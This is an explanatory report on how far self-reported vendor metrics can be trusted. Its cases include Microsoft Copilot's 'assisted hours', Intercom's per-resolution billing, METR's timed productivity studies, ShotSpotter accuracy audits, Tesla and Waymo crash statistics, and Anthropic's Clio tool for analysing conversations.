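Microsoft has a more elaborate version for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant whose audit log had gaps in 2025. Its dashboard shows managers a figure called "Copilot assisted hours" for the past 28 days. In an article about the figure, Microsoft says that its research, product and marketing teams developed it from telemetry. The documentation that Microsoft had online in May 2026 sets out the calculation:

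| Activity | Time credited | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a meeting | The meeting's length, up to the moment of the summary | None |
| Searching or summarising, including every prompt in Copilot's work chat | 6 minutes per action | 163 office workers looked up information 6 minutes faster with Copilot |
| Creating or editing text, slides or spreadsheets | 6 minutes per action | 147 office workers drafted a blog post 6 minutes faster with Copilot |

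The dashboard then multiplies the total by $72 an hour, a default that Microsoft bases on US labour statistics. That is about $150,000 for a full-time year. A customer whose staff earn less can change the rate, but the software does not save the new rate, so users have to enter it again each time they reopen the dashboard.

Microsoft's *Common Task Time Savings*, a chart of its 2023 research, shows average time falling from 24 minutes to 18 for a search and from 14 to 8 for a first draft. Six minutes is a fair summary of those two experiments, but the dashboard applies it to much smaller jobs, such as rewriting a passage or formatting a spreadsheet. If someone gets a poor answer and rephrases the question twice, the dashboard counts three prompts and 18 minutes saved. Microsoft's documentation lists "How do you feel today, Copilot?" as an example of a work-chat prompt, so under its definitions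 that question also counts as six minutes saved.

The estimate for meetings is even more generous. The same chart gives a saving of 32 minutes for catching up on a missed meeting, but the dashboard credits a full hour for summarising an hour-long meeting, even if the user attended it. If ten people attend and each request a summary, the dashboard adds ten hours to the total.

Microsoft calls these hours "assisted", not saved, describes them as broad approximations, and says the figure for creating documents is probably an undercount. These caveats are reasonable, but the same passage of the documentation uses the phrase "time savings", and a button converts the hours into dollars. A finance director who sees the dollar figure will probably read it as money saved.

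In a hypothetical firm, staff use Copilot over 28 days to summarise 2,000 hour-long meetings after they end, make 15,000 searches or summaries, and create 5,000 documents. The dashboard shows 4,000 assisted hours, valued at $288,000: 2,000 hours for the meetings, 1,500 for the searches and summaries, and 500 for the documents.

On 30 May 2025, Microsoft's *Copilot Dashboard* (2025), a notice to administrators, announced that these figures "will increase, including for prior months". The calculation would now include meetings for which someone had opened an Intelligent Recap, a set of notes written automatically by Microsoft's meeting software. Microsoft's online documentation in March 2025 had expressly excluded these meetings. Under Microsoft's published definitions, a recap counts only if a user opens the notes under the AI summary tab, and the full length of the meeting is then counted.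 If the invented firm's staff had opened recaps of another 1,500 hour-long meetings, its total would rise by 37.5%, to 5,500 hours and $396,000, without any change in how they worked.

There is a good case for the change, because people who read a recap are using the product, and recalculating earlier months keeps the new method from looking like a sudden burst of growth. But a manager who had told the board about 4,000 hours could later find 5,500 for the same month. Companies that restate their accounts show the old figure beside the new one, and a dashboard could do the same. Microsoft later moved the general release from June to early December 2025.

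Some errors went against Microsoft's interest. One fault undercounted assisted hours from 6 September to 3 November 2025, and another undercounted email drafts and summaries from June 2025 to February 2026. Microsoft could not recover the data lost in the first case, so it published a manual workaround and put notices in the product. It had not planned a similar notice about the summer 2025 gap in Copilot's audit log, which fell under its separate rules for security flaws.

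### When the log is also the bill

Some vendors charge by the event. Intercom, which sells customer-support software, launched an AI support agent called Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per "resolution". Intercom counted a resolution when the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or when the customer left after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. It called the second case an assumed resolution.

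A customer who stops replying may have got what they needed, or they may have given up, phoned instead or moved to a competitor. Suppose a shop's agent logs 6,000 resolutions in a month, of which 2,000 are confirmed and 4,000 are assumed because the customer went silent. At 99 cents per resolution, the shop pays $5,940. If a quarter of the silent customers had given up, the shop has paid $990 for failures, and each real resolution has cost about $1.19.

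This pricing still has advantages over a licence fee. The vendor earns nothing when a customer complains or asks for a person, so it has a reason to improve the answers. The shop has a reason to check the count closely, because it pays more when the count is higher. By contrast, no one loses anything directly if a free dashboard overstates the hours saved.

When a shop's customer gives up and leaves the conversation without complaining, the log records a success. A vendor paid for each logged resolution therefore gains if the button for reaching a person is hard to find. The shop's AI team may not object, because a high resolution rate also helps its case for the project. To find out whether these customers got what they needed, the shop would have to check whether they soon made contact by another route, or ask a sample of them. The vendor's log usually can't show this because it ends when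 the conversation does.

### The UK trade department's test of Copilot

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) is a useful comparison because it examined the same product and counted failures. The department gave licences to 1,000 staff from October to December 2024. About 70% were volunteers, and the department picked the rest at random. It took the number of active users from Microsoft's dashboard but collected the time data itself.

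For one week in November, the evaluators asked licence holders to record every task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They subtracted the actual time from the estimate to calculate the time saved. If someone had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted all the time spent as time lost.

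The choice of formula makes a large difference. If an official spends five minutes getting Copilot to create a presentation and then throws it away, Microsoft's formula counts six minutes saved, while the department's counts five minutes lost.

The department found small time savings on most kinds of task, with the largest on written work. Scheduling and generating images took longer with Copilot, although those results are based on only 14 and 22 recorded tasks. Among users, 72% said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the product. But the evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement.

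That last finding is weaker than it may sound. The department had no measure of total output to compare, only six colleagues took part in the group discussion for people without Copilot, and three months is a short time to change how an office works. Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary, and the time savings were based on people's own estimates. To address concerns about self-reporting, the evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The fairest reading is that Copilot saved some time, but the evaluators could not determine how people used it.

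Other parts of the UK government reported better results. The government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, including the trade department. In its article on the trial, Microsoft highlights that participants reported saving more than 25 minutes a day, and says that nine of the 12 organisations kept their licences. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) describes a separate evaluation at the Department for Work and Pensions, which estimated an average saving of 19 minutes a day among 3,549 staff and found evidence of better work. Minutes saved on a task, which a vendor naturally prefers to quote, are different from a department's output, so these figures and the trade department's can all be right.

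### What METR found when it timed people

A stronger test randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, so that the tasks done with AI are no easier than the others. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who brought 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

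Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought AI had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they couldn't.

A usage dashboard that counts prompts and finished tasks, then multiplies them by a positive number of minutes, would report a saving even if the tool had slowed people down, because this formula cannot produce a negative result.

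The 19% itself is out of date as a guide to what AI can do. In February, METR (2026) published results from a later experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers

 took part again, and their tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

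METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some programmers and tasks dropped out of the experiment. In a progress report, METR (2026) explained that programmers held back some tasks because they expected AI to speed them up. Many also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define. METR is redesigning the study. Its difficulties show that independent measurement is hard, since the more useful people find a tool, the less willing they are to work without it for a comparison.

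Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on people's own estimates. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), technical workers typically said that AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR calls surveys "flawed but useful" and says their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

### The advertising decision on Copilot

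Microsoft's productivity claims have also faced an outside review by the National Advertising Division, a body the US advertising industry set up in 1971 to check whether advertisements are truthful. In a decision dated 30 May 2025, the division examined what Microsoft's website said about Copilot (National Advertising Division, 2025).

One claim was that 67% of users "say they are more productive" after six weeks, 70% after ten and 75% after more than ten. It came from a survey in which 885 people at companies that used Copilot rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Microsoft argued that people must perceive a benefit from a tool to use it and gain from it. The Division replied that the survey measured perception, while the exact percentages and periods made the claim look objective, even with the word "say". It also noted that people know Copilot is meant to make them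 productive, which may affect their answers. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis.

The figure may also have risen from 67% to 75% because people who found Copilot useless had stopped using it before the tenth week. This could have happened if the three periods covered different groups of people, as they seem to have done.

During the inquiry, Microsoft said it had already withdrawn five other claims in the ordinary course of business, so the Division did not judge them. They included a saving of 420 hours a day, a projected return of 112% to 457% over three years, and "Writing a first draft 43% faster". The 43% figure matches Microsoft's drafting experiment, in which the time fell from 14 minutes to 8. Microsoft no longer advertises the claim, but the dashboard still used the same six-minute saving a year later.

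The Division did accept that Copilot could summarise and draft as advertised, and that file-size limits the advertisements did not mention made little difference to users. Part of the evidence was Microsoft's diagnostic data from a typical working week, which showed very few failed uploads or shortened answers. So Microsoft can count failures from its telemetry when a count helps its case, and could presumably show customers similar counts beside their assisted hours. Microsoft disagreed with the findings about its phrasing but said it would follow the recommendations.

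### When the number becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A count of Copilot summaries may be a decent sign of value while nobody is trying to raise it, because busy people mostly ask for summaries they need. If managers reward a high count, staff can raise it by opening summaries they don't read.

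Microsoft comes close to recommending this. Its article on assisted hours ends by telling leaders that "by working to increase your number" they will see benefits spread through the organisation. In fairness, people do need practice with a new tool, and a target may get them to try it. I

n none of the cases above is there evidence that staff have gamed the figure. But someone who wanted to could do it in seconds, since one click on the notes of an hour-long meeting is worth $72.

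Programming offers a clearer view of what can happen when output rises, because failures there leave traces. In a note on one AI company's figures, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) points out that eight times more code "doesn't mean 8× more research". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites telemetry from 22,000 developers collected by the company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Telemetry of this kind can't prove that AI caused the bugs, but a manager who saw only the output would have missed the increases in review time, bugs and incidents.

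The remedy is to put a measure of failure beside each measure of value, for the same period and the same set of events.

| Value metric | A cheap way to raise it | Failure measure to show beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices paid without a clerk | Make the agent stop passing on doubtful ones | Wrong, duplicate and wrongly refused payments, from a random sample checked by hand |
| Hours saved per run | Raise the assumed minutes | Clerks' correction time, and a timed comparison with and without the agent |
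| Copilot assisted hours | Open more recaps, send more prompts | Share of outputs that people discarded, and repeated prompts for the same task |
| Conversations resolved | Make it harder to reach a person | Customers who made contact again within a week by any route |
| Code changes merged | Split the work into smaller changes | Review time, bugs and incidents per change |
| Users who say they are more productive | Survey only those who still use the product | Response rate, number of people who stopped, and timed tasks |

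People can distort failure measures too. If clerks know that each correction they log counts against a project their manager likes, some will fix invoices without logging the corrections. The first row therefore relies on a random sample of all payments, including those nobody has complained about.

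## How reliable are accuracy and safety figures that vendors compute themselves?

A vendor that calculates its own accuracy rate chooses what to count in the numerator and denominator, and how it finds out about errors. The buyer usually sees only the percentage. Makers of gunshot detectors, medical software and driving systems have all advertised rates based on their own operating records. Outsiders have tried to check these rates, with mixed results.

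### Where ShotSpotter's 97% comes from

Police forces pay for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. Software picks out loud bangs and estimates where each one came from by comparing when the sound reached several sensors. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking (called ShotSpotter until 2023), then listens to the recording and decides, normally within a minute, whether to alert the police. The company has advertised an accuracy of 97% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, where a false positive is an alert sent when nobody fired a gun.

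SoundThinking hired Edgeworth Economics to check these figures. Edgeworth's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) starts from the number of alerts sent, which was 270,367 in 2022. Police forces can tell the company when they think an alert was wrong or the system missed a shooting. Company staff then review the incident and decide whether it counts as an error. Edgeworth recalculated the rates from these records and got an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, with false positives at 0.36%.

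A gunshot alert counts as correct unless a customer complains and the vendor agrees. Officers who search a dark street and find nothing often can't tell whether someone fired and left or a car backfired, and they have little reason to report an error they aren't sure of. Intercom did something similar when it billed for support conversations in which the customer had simply gone silent.

Edgeworth Analytics' consultants tested for part of this problem in an earlier version of the audit, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022). When they removed the customers who reported the fewest errors, up to the tenth percentile, the 2019 accuracy rate fell only from 97.39% to 96.65%. This is decent evidence that a few police forces that rarely report errors aren't inflating the average. But the test compares customers with one another, so it can't detect errors that no customer can notice.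 The 2023 version also contains a mistake, because the 276,132 alerts it gives for what must be 2022, with seven accounts excluded, is more than the total with those accounts included.

The San Francisco Examiner's *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a ‘marketing’ ploy* (2017) reports that the company's forensic analyst, Paul Greene, testified in an attempted murder trial that its guarantee of 80% accuracy "was put together by our sales and marketing department, not our engineers". Ralph Clark, the chief executive, described the 80% as a subscription warranty and said that customers usually got far better results.

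VICE reported Greene's testimony again in July 2021, when ShotSpotter was advertising 97% accuracy. ShotSpotter (2021) replied that the article had twisted Greene's words and that the 97% was "derived directly from police department reports". The ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client* reports that a company executive told VICE that sales and marketing had "appropriate input" on guarantees, but that the accuracy rate came from recorded detections. VICE later corrected a separate part of its reporting, on whether analysts had moved the location of a shooting by a mile.

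The company is more convincing on Greene. He was talking about a contractual promise, which a sales team can reasonably help to set, and his testimony doesn't show that anyone made up the 97%. But the company's rebuttal confirms that the 97% depends on what police departments chose to report.

### What auditors found in Chicago and New York

Two cities had records that didn't pass through the vendor. For the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), investigators followed 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 through the city's dispatch database. In New York, the city's auditors compared alerts with the police department's own tracking sheet, and published the results in June 2024 as the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. Each way of counting gives a very different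 picture of the same product:

| Figure | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's accuracy, all customers, 2022 | Roughly, alerts with no error that a customer reported and the company confirmed | Roughly, alerts sent | 97.63% |
| New York contract score, Manhattan, 2022 | Alerts sent | Alerts sent, plus shootings missed or wrongly dismissed | 78% to 93% a month |
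| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | Alerts after which police recorded a likely gun crime | All alerts that police answered | 9.1% |
| Chicago, same period | The same | Alerts with any recorded outcome | 10.9% |
| New York, June 2023 | Alerts that police confirmed as shootings at the scene | All alerts | 13% |

The New York contract score is seriously flawed because it counts false alerts as successes. If the company sends *p* alerts in a month, including false ones, and misses or dismisses *m* real shootings, its score is *p*/(*p* + *m*). In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed or dismissed 30 real shootings, so it scored 78%, below its 90% target. If it had sent another 165 false alerts, it would have scored 270/300 and met the target.

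There is no evidence that the company padded its alerts, and it responded to misses by moving and replacing sensors in Harlem. But the New York City Comptroller later refused to register a renewal of the contract, saying it broke the city's procurement rules. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* also criticised an incentive to over-report. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) calls it "absolutely false" that the company bears no contractual liability for false alerts. That denial may be correct for other cities, but New York's formula does not include false alerts.

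SoundThinking objects strongly to the low figures in the last three rows. A shooter may use a revolver, which keeps its casings, or pick the casings up. Witnesses leave or won't talk, and most people who hear gunfire don't call the police. SoundThinking (2024) accused the New York auditors of ignoring these facts and of never giving the company a proper chance to comment before publication. The police department also objected, saying detectives may confirm a shooting later. The auditors replied that nobody could test this, because the department doesn't track such later confirmations.

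The company is right on the main point, that an alert police can't confirm isn't necessarily false. The 9% or 13% is therefore closer to a minimum for real gunfire than to an accuracy rate. The company's critics have sometimes overlooked this. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter*, write that Chicago police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 alerts, but that number includes 8,346 alerts for which the database had no outcome.

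SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. That argument is circular if the question is how often alerts are right. The company's letter to New York is more persuasive because it links to recordings from alerts that police had left unconfirmed, which the company says any untrained listener would recognise as gunshots. But the company chose those recordings. An independent expert could settle much of the dispute by listening to a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, mixed with known fireworks and known gunfire, without being told which was which.

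New York's records also suggest that customers don't report all the false alerts they know about. In June 2023 the police classed 47 of 940 alerts, or 5%, as unfounded, for instance because the noise came from firecrackers. Edgeworth used customers' reports to calculate a false-alert rate of 0.36% for 2022, which would be about three in 940 alerts. New York might be unusual, but the simpler explanation is that officers closed most of these cases without complaining to the vendor.

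The auditors found that police reached the scene of an alert 1 minute 38 seconds faster, on average, than the scene of an outdoor shooting reported by telephone. The difference in publicly available data had been five minutes. SoundThinking disputes the comparison because the alerts and the calls weren't about the same shootings. Officers also spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they couldn't confirm, hours the department hadn't been adding up.

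Matthews and colleagues recommend a standard from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, under which independent testers must have their own tools, managers and budget. Edgeworth did its own calculations, but it worked for the vendor on data the vendor supplied. Independence also doesn't help much if the customer hasn't kept the right records. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* reports that North Carolina researchers evaluating ShotSpotter for the city of Fayetteville couldn't compare the accuracy of its alerts with that of emergency calls, because the data didn't show which reports police had verified on the scene.

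### One error in 100,000 of what?

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. Like any language model, it can hallucinate, which means producing a statement that is false or has no basis in the record. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same figure.

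Neither figure has a unit, so the number of errors they imply depends on what is being counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024. If the rate is one severe error per 100,000 summaries, that is at most 54 errors. If the rate is per fact and each summary states 20 facts, it is 1,080. A hospital would also want to know what made an error "severe" and who decided.

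A severe error rate below one in 100,000 summaries is very hard to verify. To be 95% confident of it, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. A vendor could instead count the errors that doctors and nurses report, but that count would leave out errors they were too busy to notice, such as an invented allergy.

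Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, concluded after an investigation that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have broken the state's consumer protection law. In September 2024 he announced a settlement with Pieces. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) refers to "false and misleading" statements about products in use at several Texas hospitals. The company paid nothing, but according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, it had to either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

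Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate", and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. It added that the agreement lasts five years, and that the attorney general can end it on request after one. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the rate was accurate. The remedy still fits the problem well, since a hospital that knows the unit and the definition of "severe" can at least check a sample of its own.

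### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In 2018 Tesla began publishing how many miles its cars travelled per crash. For the first quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 7.44 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.51 million miles without it. Tesla compared these figures with a US average of one crash for every 702,000 miles. By that comparison, Autopilot looks more than ten times as safe as ordinary driving.

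Tesla counted a crash if it set off an airbag or a similar restraint, and attributed the crash to Autopilot if the system had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact. The five-second rule is fair, because otherwise crashes in which the system switched off just before impact would not count against it.

The weak part of Tesla's safety figure for Autopilot is the comparison group. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, closed an investigation of Autopilot and noted that an airbag deploys in only 18% of the crashes reported to US police. If the same share applied to Tesla's national average, ordinary driving would have one airbag crash about every 3.9 million miles, and Autopilot would look less than twice as safe. NHTSA also found that Tesla doesn't learn of every serious crash, because a car needs a mobile signal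 and a working antenna to send its data.

Drivers also use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where cars crash less often per mile than on city streets. Comparing Teslas using Autopilot with Teslas driven without it removes the differences between makes of car but not between roads. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and drivers' ages, and most of Autopilot's advantage disappeared. He had to estimate the adjustments from other studies because Tesla hadn't released the crash and mileage data behind its rates.

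In November 2025 Tesla published more detailed figures for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It separated major collisions from minor ones, gave a figure for driving on roads other than motorways, and defined its terms. These changes answer some of the objections above, but outsiders still can't recalculate the rates because Tesla hasn't released data on individual crashes.

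### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's crash count is built from data from individual cars, and a Florida lawsuit shows how hard it can be for anyone else to get that data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

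After a crash, the car's Autopilot computer packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's servers unpack the file and index it by the ID numbers of the computer and the trip. Staff can then use it to make a video of what the system detected. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the families asked for this data in May 2023, and Tesla searched the index, found neither number, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

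In 2024 the families got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the families' lawyers hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who opened a copy of the contents. Within minutes he found the snapshot, which the car had marked for deletion, and a confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

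The families accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked the judge to decide the case in their favour without a trial. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" its central copy of the data. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and its failure a "perfect storm". He also said the data helped Tesla, because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

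Judge Beth Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay the families' costs for recovering and testing the data. She noted that the families had everything they needed three months before the trial, so the delay hadn't damaged their case. This was partly luck, because the police had kept the computers. If they had thrown them away, Tesla's honest but mistaken answer that the file didn't exist would have been the only evidence on the question.

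The recovered data did not settle who was to blame. The reconstructed video shows Autopilot detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The families' lawyers said this showed that the system detected the danger and gave no warning, whereas Tesla said it showed that the driver wasn't looking. Both interpretations fit the data, which a court could weigh only because both sides had it.

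In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The award of about $243 million consisted of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to CBT News. Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant and asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending after business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla in July.

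Tesla's published crash rates depend on its ability to find and classify the data from each crash. In this case, the company could not find the file for a fatal crash even after lawyers had asked for it, though that is not direct evidence about the rates themselves. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls, so he couldn't extract the same data from a crash today.

### What Waymo releases

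Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also computes its own safety figures and uses them to win over passengers and regulators. It lets anyone download a list of its crashes, the miles its cars have driven in each city, and the human crash rates it uses for comparison. The list includes the number of the federal report Waymo filed for each crash, so a sceptic can look up the report and check whether Waymo classified the crash correctly.

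In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, several of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. They found that over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The human rate came from police reports in the same areas, and Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This accounts for differences in road difficulty far better than a national average does.

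Published methods are useful because readers can change an assumption and recalculate the result, as they can with Waymo's figures but not with Tesla's 7.44 million miles. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for them. Anyone who thinks this too generous to Waymo can remove the adjustment, which changes a reduction of 80% to about 71%.

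Waymo still has a conflict of interest. It chooses the benchmark, supplies the mileage, and compares its new, well-maintained cars with the whole range of human drivers, including drunk drivers in old cars. It has also revised its benchmarks, mostly for good reasons, but any revision gives a company some room to choose the result. Publishing the human benchmark before driving the next million miles limits that room, because the company can't yet know which version will favor it.

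Insurance claims provide a second check. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million driverless miles and found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. They would have expected 78 and 26 from human drivers over the same distance. Swiss Re is a business partner of Waymo, so the study wasn't fully independent. But a cyclist knocked down by a Waymo car has good reason to file a claim, even if Waymo's customers are satisfied. ShotSpotter has no equivalent check, because most people harmed by a false alert don't know there was one.

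### What federal crash reports add

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or driver-assistance systems like Autopilot. The order applied if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash, a wider window than Tesla's own five seconds. NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets. Companies could no longer legally keep a serious crash from the public, and the police, hospitals or injured people might have their own records of any crash a company left out.

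Outsiders can't calculate crash rates from the spreadsheets alone, however, because the order didn't require companies to report mileage. NHTSA warns against using the spreadsheets to rank companies. A carmaker whose cars automatically send in crash data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints, so better telemetry can make it look worse. Outsiders can combine the federal reports on Waymo with the mileage it publishes, and California also collects mileage from driverless taxi companies, but the only rates available for Autopilot are Tesla's own.

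Companies could also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential. Tesla did this with its descriptions of how crashes happened, while Waymo's descriptions are public. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies more time to report and exempting some less serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Carmakers had complained of the burden, and many of the reports no longer required probably contained little safety information. But each change in the reporting threshold makes it harder to compare crash data across years.

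### Agreeing on the test first

A figure can be unreliable even when its formula is public. New York had a stated denominator and a target fixed in the contract, but the formula still rewarded false alerts. The city lacked an error count that didn't depend on customer complaints, although its police department already held most of the data needed to produce one.

A buyer can arrange this fairly cheaply when errors aren't too rare. Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent advertises that 99.5% of the agent's payments are correct. Before anyone looks at the results, the buyer and vendor agree to include every payment made in March, and to treat a payment as wrong if it went to the wrong supplier, was for the wrong amount, or duplicated an earlier one. A reviewer then picks 1,000 of these payments at random from the bank's list and checks them against the suppliers' paperwork.

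If the advertised rate is right, the reviewer should find about five errors. Twelve or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 150 such samples, so the vendor would need to explain that result. At five minutes a payment, the check would take one person about two weeks.

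## What happens when AI labs report on their own users' conversations?

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, hold the records of what people ask chatbots and how the models answer. The buyer of an AI agent that handles invoices can check its work against the bank's list of payments, but nobody outside a lab has a comparable list for a chatbot. Lab staff search these records for abuse, use them to decide what to improve, and publish research from them on how much AI helps people. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that such data is "concentrated in a handful of labs". Other researchers can read what the labs publish, which often answers the labs' own questions, or study public collections of chats, which contain an unusual amount of casual use.

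### How Clio works

Anthropic studies conversations with a tool it called Clio and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how staff can use it to find patterns in millions of conversations without reading them:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Ordinary software adds simple counts, such as the number of messages.
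2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into groups called clusters.
3. The software drops any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
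5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
6. The software arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a lab could afford to run it often. The paper gives reasons other than cost for why labs publish so little, including privacy and the risk that competitors could learn about a lab's customers from usage data.

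When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one case, staff found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Staff also used Clio to look for harms nobody had predicted, both after launching a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections.

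They also used it to check Anthropic's automatic abuse filters. The filters had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, but had flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of role-play with "sensitive themes". A company interested only in good publicity would probably not have published that figure.

Clio also helps with product decisions. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff on how they made Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. They hired people to write new training examples on topics Clio had found, and did not train on the conversations themselves.

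Clio's privacy rules make common benefits much more likely than rare harms to appear in Anthropic's published research, even if nobody at the company wants that result. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster too small to keep. Suppose Claude gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations, so with that threshold the software would drop them or merge them into a broader cluster. Help with emails would easily pass. The threshold exists for a good reason, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't find rare behaviour or prove that something never happens.

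### Anthropic's estimate of productivity gains

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, uses Clio to match conversations to O*NET, a standard American list of the tasks in each occupation. At first it tracked which tasks people brought to Claude. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025) estimated how much time Claude saved them.

The sample was 100,000 conversations from Claude's free and paid plans for individuals. Claude read each one and estimated how many hours a competent professional would need for the work without AI and how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks on average would have taken 1.4 hours without AI and took about 80% less time with it. At the higher end, Claude estimated that teachers developing a curriculum had finished 4.5 hours of work in 11 minutes.

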